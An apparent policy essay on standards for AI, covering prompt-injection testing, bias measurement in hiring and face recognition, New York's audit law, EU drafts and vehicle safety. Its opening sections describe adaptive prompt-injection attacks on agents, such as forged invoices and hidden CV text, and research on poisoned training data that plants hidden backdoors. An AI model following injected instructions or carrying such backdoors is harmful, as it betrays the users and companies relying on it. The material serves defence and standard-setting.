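Newer models do much better on some tests. According to The Decoder, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. On a general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for an earlier model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports similar or better results on every prompt injection test it covers. But attackers do not choose their methods at random, and even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of attacks, zero failures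 would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%.

A good score on a public test can also be a poor predictor of how a model will do against a better attacker. Recent Gemini models let through less than 1% of the attacks carried over from a Gray Swan competition. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) then put one of them, Gemini 4 Argon, through a harder test. In each of 100 scenarios, a model was doing a job for a user, such as booking a tutor, while an attacker tried to make it take an unrelated action, such as recording a blood pressure reading. The attacker was a team of 16 AI agents that shared notes and had up to 320 attempts between them.

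Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust of the seven models tested, withstood the attack in 87 scenarios after 150 attempts, but in only 66 after all 320. Three models with published weights each withstood it in only one scenario. Google DeepMind's researchers had switched off the defences that normally surround the Gemini models, and the unrelated actions were harmless, so the models had less reason to refuse them. The results measure how well a model sticks to its user's instructions, and the rate of harmful break-ins in a finished product could be much lower.

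The results depended heavily on the attacker's ability. Gemini 4 Argon withstood the attack in all 100 scenarios for 150 attempts when older Gemini models ran it, but failed in 13 scenarios when the attacker was Gemini 4 Argon itself. An unchanged product could therefore pass a test in the spring and fail it in the autumn because better attacking models had come out in between.

Attackers can also tamper with a model earlier, through its training data. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. A month later, Clarke and colleagues found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean examples to poisoned ones can strengthen a hidden backdoor. A standard that required developers only to screen their data, or to keep the poisoned share small, would offer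 less protection than it appears to.

### Limiting what a deceived model can do

No standard can guarantee that a model will never be deceived, so the most useful requirements concern what happens when it is. David C recommends safeguards that do not depend on a language model's judgement. One rule he likes is that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person has. Under this rule, an agent that reads email from strangers could use only the tools the company would give a stranger.

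Suppose an agent reads a company's email and pays its invoices, up to $50,000 at a time, and each forged invoice has a 1% chance of deceiving it. If an attacker sends 100 of them and the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The attacker therefore has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

The company could train the model to be twice as hard to deceive, block a sender after ten attempts, or limit how much the agent may pay without a person's approval. The table assumes that every successful attack costs the company the largest payment allowed.

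| Measure | Chance of at least one success | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | $50,000 |
| Success rate halved to 0.5% | 39% | $25,000 |
| Attacker blocked after 10 attempts | 10% | $5,000 |
| Payments limited to $500 | 63% | $500 |
| Payments limited and attacker blocked | 10% | $50 |

The payment limit cuts the average loss by 99% without making the model harder to deceive. But someone has to approve the larger invoices, and may start approving them out of habit. The company would also need a daily limit on total payments, or the attacker could send many small invoices. David C's rule on privileges, strictly applied, would stop the agent from paying suppliers' invoices, since suppliers write them. A list of approved suppliers that the agent cannot change would be a reasonable compromise.

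A payment limit also suits a technical standard because testers can check it without finding an attack that works. They can assume that the attacker fully controls the model, send the forbidden payment request directly, and see whether the bank's software refuses it. Every competent tester should get the same result, and that result should hold against cleverer attackers.

Some evidence suggests that safeguards outside the model hold up better. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, which checks an agent's actions against a separate policy. With Progent in place, standard attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time on average, and an adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. With no defence, standard attacks succeeded 58% of the time in a workplace messaging system and 19% in banking. But the researchers tried only one handwritten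 adaptive attack, and they call the contrast with other defences suggestive. An attack like the one Kurakin and colleagues used would be a harder test.

An attack's chance of success also depends on how much discretion the user gives the agent. In *AutoDojo* (2026), attacks on an undefended model in banking tasks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action to the agent, but 13.9% when the user specified the task fully. An instruction like "deal with this email" is therefore riskier than "pay this supplier $240". For payments, a standard could require agents to ask the user for the amount and recipient before opening any outside document.

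Limits of this kind help less with the hiring tool, because the tool can only give a score, and a falsely high score is what the applicant wants. The employer can require a manager to read each CV before offering an interview, so that hidden text can only get the CV read. If the employer will not pay for that, it may be better not to use the tool.

### Testing again and again

A requirement to test for prompt injection means little unless it specifies the attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), gives shared names to attacks on machine learning systems and to ways of reducing their effects. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition that concentrates on attacks against AI agents, with comments due by 18 December. The taxonomy sorts attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life at which they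 happen, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. NIST intends it to inform other standards. An auditor could use it to state which attacks a test covered and which it left out, though it does not set a pass mark.

The standard must also specify the number of attempts, because success rates rise with repeated attempts by an amount that simple arithmetic doesn't predict. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 when it operated a computer through its graphical interface. Without safeguards, an attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have passed 99% within 25 attempts. Evidently, nearly every attempt fails in some settings, so repetition raises the success rate less.

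Attackers who learn from their failures instead succeed more often than a constant success rate would predict. In the test by Kurakin and colleagues, attacks on Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 13 of the 100 scenarios within 150 attempts. At a constant rate, they would have succeeded in about 26 by the 320th attempt, but the actual number was 34. A result from 15 attempts is therefore a poor basis for predicting the result after several hundred.

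A model's resistance to attack also depends on where it is used. In a constrained coding environment, Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts without any safeguards. A certificate for "the model" would hide differences between settings. A better certificate would cover a product in a particular setting and state the number of attempts and which model or people carried out the attack.

Testers should also check that a defence leaves the product usable. *AutoDojo* describes a filter that cut the success rate of fixed attacks on one model to zero. But the share of ordinary tasks the model completed fell from 89.5% to 54.4%, and adaptive attacks still succeeded 8.2% of the time. A company that had to report only the result for fixed attacks would look well protected.

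False alarms are a particular problem because most pages are harmless. A small detector that Chen and colleagues trained wrongly flagged 1.35% of harmless pages in its best format. If one page in 1,000 contained an injection, an agent that read 100,000 pages would encounter 100 injections, and the detector would raise about 1,350 false alarms. GPT-6 Astra, the general-purpose model with the highest overall detection score, would raise nearly 14,000. Chen and colleagues also found that some models recognised an injection when asked to look for one but followed the same injection while doing a task. A detection score therefore cannot replace testing the agent on tasks.

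Someone has to repeat these tests whenever the product changes or much stronger attacking models appear. Musser and colleagues recommended in 2023 that governments go beyond writing standards and provide test facilities or make audits possible. The case for this is stronger now, because a small company could hardly assemble a team of attacking agents for every new release. A public facility could also keep some of its tests secret so developers could not train their models to pass them.

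### Monitoring and a deadline for response

An attacker usually needs several attempts, and the failed ones leave traces. David C advises companies to log enough to spot these attempts, possibly including everything the model reads and writes and every tool it uses. A run of refused payments to an unknown account may be the first sign that somebody is refining an attack. In the invoice example, blocking the sender after ten attempts cut the average loss by 90%. Blocking works only if the company notices the attempts and can tell they come from the same source.

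CISA's three-day deadline for fixing dangerous software flaws depends on a patch usually being available. For prompt injection, a standard could instead set a deadline for containing the attack. It might give a company one hour to withdraw the agent's permission to make payments, a day to find and reverse false payments, and a week to add the new attack to its regular tests. These figures are illustrative, and the right ones depend on how fast the agent can do damage. An auditor could check whether the company meets the deadlines by staging an attack without warning and timing the response.

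NIST has no settled guidance on such deadlines yet. After its May workshop on AI incidents, it listed updating its general guidelines on responding to security incidents as a future task. Whoever writes the deadline must also define its trigger carefully. A rule that covered only "control incidents", as NIST, NSA and CISA define them, would miss prompt injection, because an adversary directs the agent's actions in that attack.

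## Setting a standard for bias from training data and design

People who doubt that standards can govern AI often point to bias that comes from training data, such as the hiring tool's low scores for parents. Engineers can measure this bias, sometimes very precisely, but a tool can rarely make every measurement equal across groups, so a standard must first say which one should be equal.

### Why measures of fairness conflict

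Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, imagines a tool that screens job applicants in blue shoes and in red shoes. Half of the blue-shoe applicants are qualified, but only a fifth of the red-shoe applicants are. Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply. Four rates describe how the tool treats a group:

- The base rate (p) is the share of applicants who are qualified.
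- The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of recommended applicants who are qualified.
- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of qualified applicants whom the tool fails to recommend.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unqualified applicants whom the tool recommends.

The first three rates determine the fourth, as *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) shows:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

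Suppose the tool has a PPV of 80% and an FNR of 20% for both groups. It then recommends 400 of the 500 qualified blue-shoe applicants. Those 400 make up 80% of its recommendations in that group, so it must also recommend 100 of the 500 unqualified applicants, an FPR of 20%. In the red-shoe group, it recommends 160 of the 200 qualified applicants and 40 of the 800 unqualified ones, an FPR of 5%. The equation gives the same FPRs: 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for the blue-shoe group and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for the red-shoe group.

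An employer can trust this tool's recommendations equally for both groups, and a qualified applicant in either group has an 80% chance of getting an interview. But an unqualified applicant in blue shoes is four times as likely to get an interview as one in red shoes. The company can make the false positive rates equal only by letting another rate differ between the groups.

| What the company equalises | Blue-shoe applicants recommended | Red-shoe applicants recommended | What stays unequal |
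|---|---|---|---|
| PPV and FNR | 500 (400 qualified) | 200 (160 qualified) | FPR: 20% and 5% |
| PPV and FPR | 125 (100 qualified) | 200 (160 qualified) | FNR: 80% and 20% |
| PPV and number recommended | 200 (160 qualified) | 200 (160 qualified) | FNR: 68% and 20%; FPR: 8% and 5% |
| FNR and FPR | 425 (400 qualified) | 200 (160 qualified) | PPV: 94% and 80% |

The last row requires a tool that makes fewer mistakes about blue-shoe applicants, and even that tool leaves a gap. When base rates differ, the conflict disappears only if the tool never recommends an unqualified person.

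Which row is fairest depends on who is harmed by each error, so measurement alone cannot settle it. A qualified applicant loses a job through a false negative, so equal FNRs matter most to that person, while the employer may care mainly about PPV. When a tool predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime, a false positive may help keep someone in jail who would not reoffend. In the data that *Fair prediction with disparate impact* examines, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With those base rates, a tool with equal PPV and FNR for both groups would wrongly label black defendants who would not reoffend as dangerous at about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants who would not reoffend. People who accept these figures can still disagree about whether the tool is fair. Those who think wrongful detention is the worst error will call it unfair, while others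 will call it fair because its warnings are equally reliable for both groups.

The base rates may be wrong too. In hiring data, "qualified" often means that a manager once hired someone similar. Suppose 500 of the red-shoe applicants could do the job, but only 200 of them are recorded as qualified. The tool in the first row recommends 200 red-shoe applicants in total, so it misses at least 60% of the capable ones, yet a test based on the records would give an FNR of 20%. Changing the formula would not correct the records, but a standard could require better evidence, such as results from trial shifts.

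### Measuring bias in face recognition

Bias in face recognition is easier to measure because the tester knows whether two photographs show the same person. A false positive occurs when the software matches photographs of two different people, and a false negative occurs when it fails to match two photographs of the same person. NIST tests algorithms that companies submit and publishes the results.

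In 2019 NIST found that most of the algorithms it tested were more accurate for some demographic groups than for others. The gaps were much larger for false positives than for false negatives. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* cites one algorithm that falsely matched black women 0.1% of the time, ten times the rate for white men. The association stresses that even the higher rate was low.

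The number of false matches depends on how many comparisons the software makes. A phone that compares one stranger's face with its owner's would wrongly unlock once in 1,000 tries at the higher rate, for black women, and once in 10,000 at the lower rate, for white men. If the police compare a photograph with those of 10,000 other people from the same demographic group, they should expect about ten false matches for a black woman and one for a white man. This assumes that the software compares the pictures one by one and that the police use the same settings. NIST warns that some search software works differently and needs its own tests.

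NIST's *FRTE Demographics* page, whose tables date from March 2025, compares results across five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes. To compare false matches, NIST adjusts each algorithm so that about three in 100,000 comparisons produce one overall. It then reports the rates for the best and worst groups and the ratio between them, among other measures. A buyer can see whether an algorithm that does well on average does poorly for a particular group, such as older women from one region.

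The tests also help locate the cause. False positive rates can differ between groups even in excellent photographs, possibly because the training data contained too few faces from one group. False negatives depend heavily on picture quality. Poor lighting can underexpose dark skin, and a camera that staff do not adjust for very tall or short people photographs them at a bad angle. A developer can address the differences in false positives by retraining the algorithm, and an airport can address false negatives with better lamps and cameras.

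Face recognition has become much more accurate. Grother, who works on the tests at NIST, gives the example of two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, while one from 2024 and one from 2025 matched them strongly. NIST expects the most accurate algorithms to have smaller gaps between groups because they make fewer errors overall. But the ratio between groups' error rates can stay the same while errors fall. If both rates in the industry group's example fell to a hundredth of what they were, black women would still face ten times as many false matches as white men, but searching the 10,000 photographs would produce one false match every ten searches instead of ten per search.

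The tests have probably helped, because their published results give developers a reason to improve and buyers a way to compare products. But deep neural networks transformed the field over the same years, so the tests were not the only cause of the improvement.

In 2024 ISO/IEC issued ISO/IEC 19795-10, a standard for measuring and reporting how the performance of biometric systems varies between demographic groups. It gives laboratories a common method, so buyers can compare their reports. *Input wanted on draft standard update for operational biometric systems testing* (Burt, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the responsible committee released a new working draft in the same series, for testing systems in operation. Such tests can reveal problems that laboratory photographs will not, such as a badly placed camera.

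People still have to decide how to use the software. Suppose the police search ten million photographs for a shoplifter whose picture is not among them. Even if the software falsely matches only one stranger in a million, it will produce about ten matches, all of innocent people. The police can set a stricter threshold for a match, but they will miss more of the people they are looking for. Grother describes this threshold as the system owner's way of carrying out a policy.

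If an officer arrests one of those ten people without further evidence, the mistake is in how the police used the match. Better training data would make such matches rarer, but it would not stop officers from treating them as proof. Equal error rates would only spread the mistaken arrests more evenly. A law could do more by requiring independent evidence before an arrest.

### New York City's audit law

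New York City tried to reduce bias in hiring by making employers measure it. Its Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and covers software that plays a large part in hiring or promotion decisions. Each year, employers must have an independent auditor compare the software's results by race, ethnicity and sex. They must then publish the audit report and tell applicants that they use the software. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) calls the law the first attempt to create an auditing regime for commercial machine-learning systems.

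The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate for the group selected most often. The tool in the first row of the table selects 20% of red-shoe applicants and 50% of blue-shoe applicants, so its impact ratio is 0.40. As a rule of thumb, US employment regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8, or four-fifths, as a reason to investigate. The tool is well below that threshold, although it gives qualified applicants from both groups the same chance of selection. The impact ratio does not account for qualifications, which is a weakness if the records of who is qualified are sound but an advantage if they are biased.

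The city chose a measure but set no limit, so under this law an employer with a ratio of 0.40 can publish it and keep using the tool. Other discrimination laws still apply, but the four-fifths rule is now in dispute. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, reports that a federal memo of June 2026 argued against enforcing discrimination law based on unequal results alone.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The missing documents did not prove violations, because the law leaves employers largely free to decide whether it applies to them. An employer needs an audit if a tool's score counts for 60% of a hiring decision, but may not need one if the same tool's score counts for 30% and the interview for 40%. The researchers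 call this "null compliance" because outsiders cannot tell whether an employer that posts nothing is breaking the law or is not covered by it.

Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. That is weak evidence that the tools were fair, because employers with bad results had good reason not to publish them. By the researchers' estimate, not publishing could cost an employer at most $547,500 a year in fines, while publishing a bad result might lead to a much more expensive discrimination case. Suppose 36 employers commissioned audits and half got ratios below 0.8. If only the other half published, the public would see 18 audits, all with ratios of at least 0.8.

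Published audit reports remained scarce. In early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) gathered all they could find, which came to 44 reports covering 116 audits.

A good technical standard could have helped with some of the law's problems. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules left auditors, or a standards body, to work out how to access an algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe further problems with data reliability and with calculating impact ratios. They work for an auditing company, so they have seen these problems in practice but also stand to benefit from more demanding audits.

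Even a correct calculation can conceal bias. A Stanford study reported in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) found that hiring tools could pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role. This can happen when an audit combines different jobs in one figure. Suppose 100 blue-shoe and 100 red-shoe applicants apply for each of two jobs. The tool selects 60 blue-shoe and 30 red-shoe applicants for the cashier job, and the reverse for the warehouse job. Each group has 90 selections out of 200 applications, so the combined impact ratio is 1.0, which indicates parity, but red-shoe applicants are half as likely as blue-shoe applicants to be selected for the cashier job. A standard could require a separate figure for each job, although small employers may have too few applicants for those figures to mean much.

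In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City enforced its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", partly because the city mishandled complaints and got compliance reviews wrong. According to AI Audits USA, a vendor's website, the city found one problem among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations in the same group. Enforcement relied on complaints, but the comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), pointed out that applicants often did not know that AI had screened them.

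The city has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits. In October 2026, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* described the city as building a more concrete strategy for regulating AI's effects on workers. Better enforcement should produce more reports, but it would not by itself set a limit on the impact ratio.

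Since January 2026, Illinois's human rights law has instead prohibited employers from using AI in a discriminatory way and required them to give notice that they use it (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). The ban makes the employer responsible for the result, which avoids one of the main weaknesses of New York's approach. But a complainant would still have to prove discrimination, which would require the measurements that New York has struggled to obtain.

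Nobody knows whether New York's law has reduced discrimination. The city has no figures from before the law for comparison, and there are no results to study from employers who do not publish them. The law shows that a duty to measure bias achieves little when companies can decide whether it applies to them, face no limit on how much bias the results may show, and are unlikely to be caught breaking it. More precise instructions for auditors would not have fixed any of these problems.

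### What the European and international documents require

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, to look for bias in their data and take steps against it. A European committee is writing a standard, prEN 18283, to explain how. The draft opened for public comment in October 2026, later than the EU had planned for its AI standards.

According to Napolitano, the draft requires a company to identify the groups at risk, starting from the characteristics listed in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as sex, race, age and disability. For each risk, the company must choose a measure of bias and justify the choice. Before it runs the tests, it must also decide what errors it will tolerate. The company records all of this in a "bias profile" in the system's technical documentation.

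The requirement to fix tolerances in advance is valuable. A company that tested the tool in the first row of the table and then chose its measure could report equal PPVs and omit the impact ratio of 0.40. Under the draft, it would have to commit to a measure before testing. But the company still chooses the size of the permitted gap, and the standard sets no limit that an inspector could use to reject that choice. The draft's entry on the website of DIN, the German standards body (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), says that it covers bias unwanted by the developer and the deployer "according to their specification of the AI system". A supermarket that sincerely believes recent experience matters might not regard a penalty for career gaps as unwanted. An authority could object that the penalty falls mostly on women, but it would have to make that argument under discrimination law.

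The draft also requires a company to show that its system is acceptable, instead of letting it assume so until a test finds a problem. This matters most with small samples, because a company could otherwise pass by collecting too little data to find a problem. Suppose a company tests 50 applicants from each group and selects 25 from each. The measured gap is zero, but with the usual 95% margin of error, the true gap could be almost 20 percentage points in either direction. To narrow that margin to five points, the company would need about 770 applicants from each group.

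Companies must test their data and the system's output, but the draft only recommends testing what happens in the real world. Napolitano gives an example of what testing only the data and output could miss. The campaign group Global Witness placed job advertisements on Facebook in France without aiming them at either sex. Facebook showed the advertisement for preschool teachers to women 93% of the time and the one for mechanics to women 6% of the time. The French equality regulator found this discriminatory in October 2025. Facebook's owner, Meta, argued that its algorithms simply try to reach the people most interested in an advertisement. Global Witness found the pattern by observing who saw the advertisements. A company that treated a user's predicted interest as the correct output could test that output carefully and still not count the pattern as bias.

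The related draft on risk management, prEN 18228, is similar. It requires companies to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels", according to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management (CEN/CENELEC JTC21)*.

ISO/IEC's documents provide vocabulary and methods for addressing bias. *Operationalising AI bias standards* (Smith, 2023) summarises ISO/IEC TR 24027, a technical report that defines 23 types of bias and describes ways to assess and treat them. A later specification, *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (ISO/IEC, 2024), focuses on treating bias in models that sort cases into categories or predict a number. Europe adopted it in October 2024 for an initial three years. After two years, members will be asked whether to turn it into a full European standard, according to CEN-CENELEC's notice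 *ISO/IEC TS 12791:2024* (2024). Neither the report nor the specification would give an employer a limit on how large a difference between groups is acceptable.

A company can learn much from these documents about where bias comes from and how to look for it. For certification, they are closer to management standards, because two companies could both follow the European draft and still sell tools with very different gaps between groups. The draft is still more demanding than NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, since it requires a company to commit to a measure and a tolerance.

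### Who should decide how much bias is acceptable

Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, argue that the AI Act hands difficult questions about values to bodies whose expertise is mainly technical. These bodies arguably lack the authority to settle such questions themselves, but if they wait until everyone with an interest agrees, they may never finish. Bias also depends so much on context that a single standard could easily be too vague to guide anyone or too rigid for the variety of AI systems.

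The way the committees work adds to the concern. Harmonised standards form part of EU law, but the public cannot see the AI committee's minutes or membership list. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained that large technology companies dominate the work. In September 2025 the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry, noting in *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that the committee has to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones.

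The Commission had already defended the process in January 2025, saying that transparency was a principle of the standards bodies and part of their code of conduct. It said that data protection and copyright prevented it from publishing the minutes, and that exceptionally many civil society experts were taking part. In April 2026 the European Ombudsman welcomed the Commission's more detailed answers but found that important questions about transparency remained. The Ombudsman had announced on 27 November, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), that it had asked the Commission to make the process more open.

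Publishing the minutes would let outsiders see who argued for what, but it would not give an engineer from a software company a mandate to decide how many qualified women a hiring tool may overlook. The European draft avoids this problem only by leaving the decision to the company that sells the tool, which has less right to make it than the committee does.

It would be better for the law to set the limit and a standard to set the method. In drink-driving rules, legislators set the blood alcohol limit and engineers decide how to test the breathalyser. For hiring tools, a legislature might decide that the false negative rates of two groups may differ by no more than five percentage points. A standards committee would then specify how to establish who is qualified, how many applicants to test and how to calculate the margin of error. This division keeps the advantages that Davis and Schmidt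 see in standards: technical expertise, faster revision and more certainty for companies about what the law requires.

The division is less clear than it is for alcohol. Legislators would have to choose the measure as well as the number, because limiting the impact ratio would reject different tools than limiting false negatives. They would also have to decide which groups to compare, or parents with career gaps might be left out. Even the method for establishing who is qualified involves a value judgement, since a committee that accepts past hiring decisions as evidence also accepts any bias in them. Legislators could reasonably rule out such evidence and let experts choose among trial shifts, work samples and other tests.

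No single limit on bias would suit hiring, lending and policing, and a parliament cannot debate one for each kind of software. It could let a public regulator set the limits, and require the regulator to consult the people affected, explain its decisions and defend them in court. Companies would probably design their tools to only just meet the regulator's limit, so the regulator should also collect the tools' results and check whether other gaps between groups are growing.

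Legislators may decline to set limits because any figure permits some inequality and will offend somebody. Publishing the bias profiles would then be a useful second best. The draft lets only companies and the authorities see them, so a rejected applicant cannot find out which measure a company chose or how large a gap it accepted. Publication would let applicants, researchers and rival vendors challenge the company's choice, though it would not make that choice legitimate.

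## Governing harm from deployment and everyday use

Engineers have long written standards for accidents that involve no attacker, which suggests that standards could govern AI well beyond its security. The best evidence against this comes from cases in which the harm results from how people use a system. The hiring tool, for example, could pass every security test and bias audit, and the care homes could still use it to put the wrong people on night duty.

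### Why safer components may not reduce harm

Scholars of sociotechnical harm distinguish a hazard, the possibility of future harm, from harm that has already happened. AI governance mostly consists of getting each company to reduce the hazards in its own component. The model developer tests the model, the data supplier filters the data, and the app maker blocks certain answers. All of them can report progress while just as many people get hurt, because the harm depends on how the components, people and institutions interact.

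Suppose people use several apps to make 1,000 abusive images a month, 600 of them on one popular app. That app starts refusing all these requests, and users make 500 of the 600 images on the other apps instead. An auditor could truthfully certify that the popular app's abuse rate has fallen to zero, even though the total across all apps has fallen by only 10%.

Automation also changes the work around it. A care-home manager who used to call each applicant's last employer may stop once the software scores applicants. The home then loses a safeguard that nobody had listed as part of the system, and testing the software would not reveal the loss.

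These scholars want risk assessment to start with the people who might be hurt and work back to the causes. They point to Hurricane Katrina, which killed nearly 1,400 people. The authorities afterward built a $14.5 billion flood control system for New Orleans, but the broken levees were only one cause of the deaths. Weakened public services and crumbling infrastructure also contributed.

The levee example is less persuasive than it seems, because a levee that holds prevents the flood however poor the public services behind it. Fixing one component is enough when the harm cannot happen unless that component fails. The argument is much stronger for the image apps, where users can cause the same harm by other means.

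### The case of AI-made sexual images

Many organisations may need to act when sexual images of real people are made or shared without their consent. A training set can contain a real intimate image, a model can produce a fake one of an identifiable person, and a website can spread either.

In 2024 several model developers promised the White House that they would source their data responsibly, remove nude images from the training data of certain models, and stress-test their models. Companies that assemble datasets are probably better placed than developers to source data responsibly, because they choose what goes in and one clean-up benefits every model trained on the result. They still need help to recognise the nude images, and can use databases maintained by StopNCII and Take It Down, two non-profit services that work with victims.

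Developers have more control over what their models produce. A tester could give an image model photographs of adult volunteers, ask it in several hundred different ways to undress them, and count how often it complies. This test would suit a technical standard, although the standard would not bind someone who runs a published model at home.

The spread of intimate images is harder to test for because the harm depends on consent, which the picture does not show. Some scholars would therefore let victims decide what platforms must remove. A 2022 US law lets victims sue people who disclose intimate images of them. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 covers real and fake images, targets people who knowingly publish them, and requires platforms to remove them when a victim gives notice. Payment companies have agreed to restrict the services they provide to businesses that trade in such images, and the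 code-sharing site GitHub has agreed to prohibit software designed to make them.

From cases like this, the scholars draw four recommendations for policymakers:

- Map all the technical and organisational components that contribute to a particular harm before choosing where to act.
- Make deployers responsible for the risks of their own specific uses, instead of every risk that AI might pose.
- Rely less on developers and deployers working alone, and require or encourage them to bring in outsiders with relevant expertise.
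- Pay for the research, tools and staff needed to assess systems in use, including staff outside the companies.

The second recommendation would have helped most with the hiring tool. A care home can ask whether supermarket experience predicts good care at night, even if it cannot assess every danger of language models. But a home that wants to save money on recruitment is a poor judge of its own hiring shortcut, and the third recommendation addresses this weakness.

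The recommendations include less guidance on how to tell whether harm has fallen. A map of the contributing components can grow indefinitely, and twenty organisations that each do a little may blame one another when the abuse continues. Someone would have to estimate how many people become victims each year, before and after the measures. Reports from victims would be a start, though better reporting tools would raise the count even if abuse were falling.

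### Vehicle standards for accidents without an attacker

Car makers already sort risks by cause. The ISO 26262 series covers faults, such as a failed electronic part, and ISO/SAE 21434 covers attacks. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers dangers that arise without a fault or an attack. ISO (2022) gives examples such as software that misperceives its surroundings or makes an unexpected decision, and says these causes are particularly relevant to machine learning.

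Under ISO 21448, a hazard is a potential source of harm that results from dangerous behaviour by the vehicle. Engineers look for a design weakness and a "triggering condition" that makes it lead to such behaviour. For example, software may give too much weight to avoiding other traffic. The trigger is another vehicle coming too close while a row of cones closes the next lane. The car swerves between the cones and drives on at speed, hurting any road worker in its way.

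The engineers can respond by changing the software or by restricting where the car may go. The written description of the conditions in which the car may operate is called its operational design domain, a concept Khlaaf wants to apply to other AI systems. The car also needs a safe response if it leaves those conditions, such as stopping or handing control to a driver.

ISO 21448 covers people as well as machinery. Its analysis includes confusing displays, the behaviour of other road users, and foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road because the car seems to be handling the driving. It excludes deliberate acts that clearly violate the system's intended use. This engineering standard therefore already includes much of what the scholars ask for.

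The manufacturer must also set an acceptance criterion, which defines how much risk is reasonable. ISO suggests deriving it from traffic statistics, as one accident per a certain number of kilometres, but does not supply the number. Two manufacturers could therefore both follow ISO 21448 and accept different levels of risk, as two employers could under the European draft on bias.

Inspectors cannot tell from an automated vehicle's software alone whether it is safe. Khlaaf notes that many techniques for building confidence in ordinary safety software, including formal mathematical verification, do not yet apply to machine learning. Manufacturers instead assemble a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough for the market. The law firm adds that the draft UN rules on automated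 driving, which took about ten years to finalise, relied on safety cases instead of a single performance figure.

A UN forum adopted rules for driverless vehicles in June 2026. They require audited safety management, a data recorder in each vehicle, continuous monitoring after deployment, and evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The car must drive at least as well as a competent human. Regulators will still have to decide how to measure competence, but they will have records of what the cars did.

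### Waymo's record on city streets

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, provides the best public test of how safe driverless cars are in use. Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares the number of crashes they had with an estimate of how many average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

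| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human estimate, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

These rates imply about 182 injury crashes for Waymo, compared with 1,023 for human drivers. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault. Nearly half of its injury crashes were rear-end collisions, the type that improved least, by 48%. Injury crashes with pedestrians fell by 93%.

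Waymo produced these figures and stands to gain from favorable results. But federal rules require it to report its crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, and it publishes the report numbers so that other researchers can repeat the analysis. Quartz (2026) noted that the research was peer reviewed. These figures are therefore much better evidence than an internal test that outsiders cannot see.

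The human injury crash rate is less certain than Waymo's. It comes from police records, which miss many crashes, so Waymo adjusts it upward for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates go unreported. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would be about 74% lower than the human rate instead of 82% lower. The human rate also varies far more between cities than Waymo's does. It is 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, while Waymo's rates in those cities are 0.67 and 0.56. Even if the human estimate for San Francisco were double the true rate, Waymo would still have 80% fewer injury crashes there.

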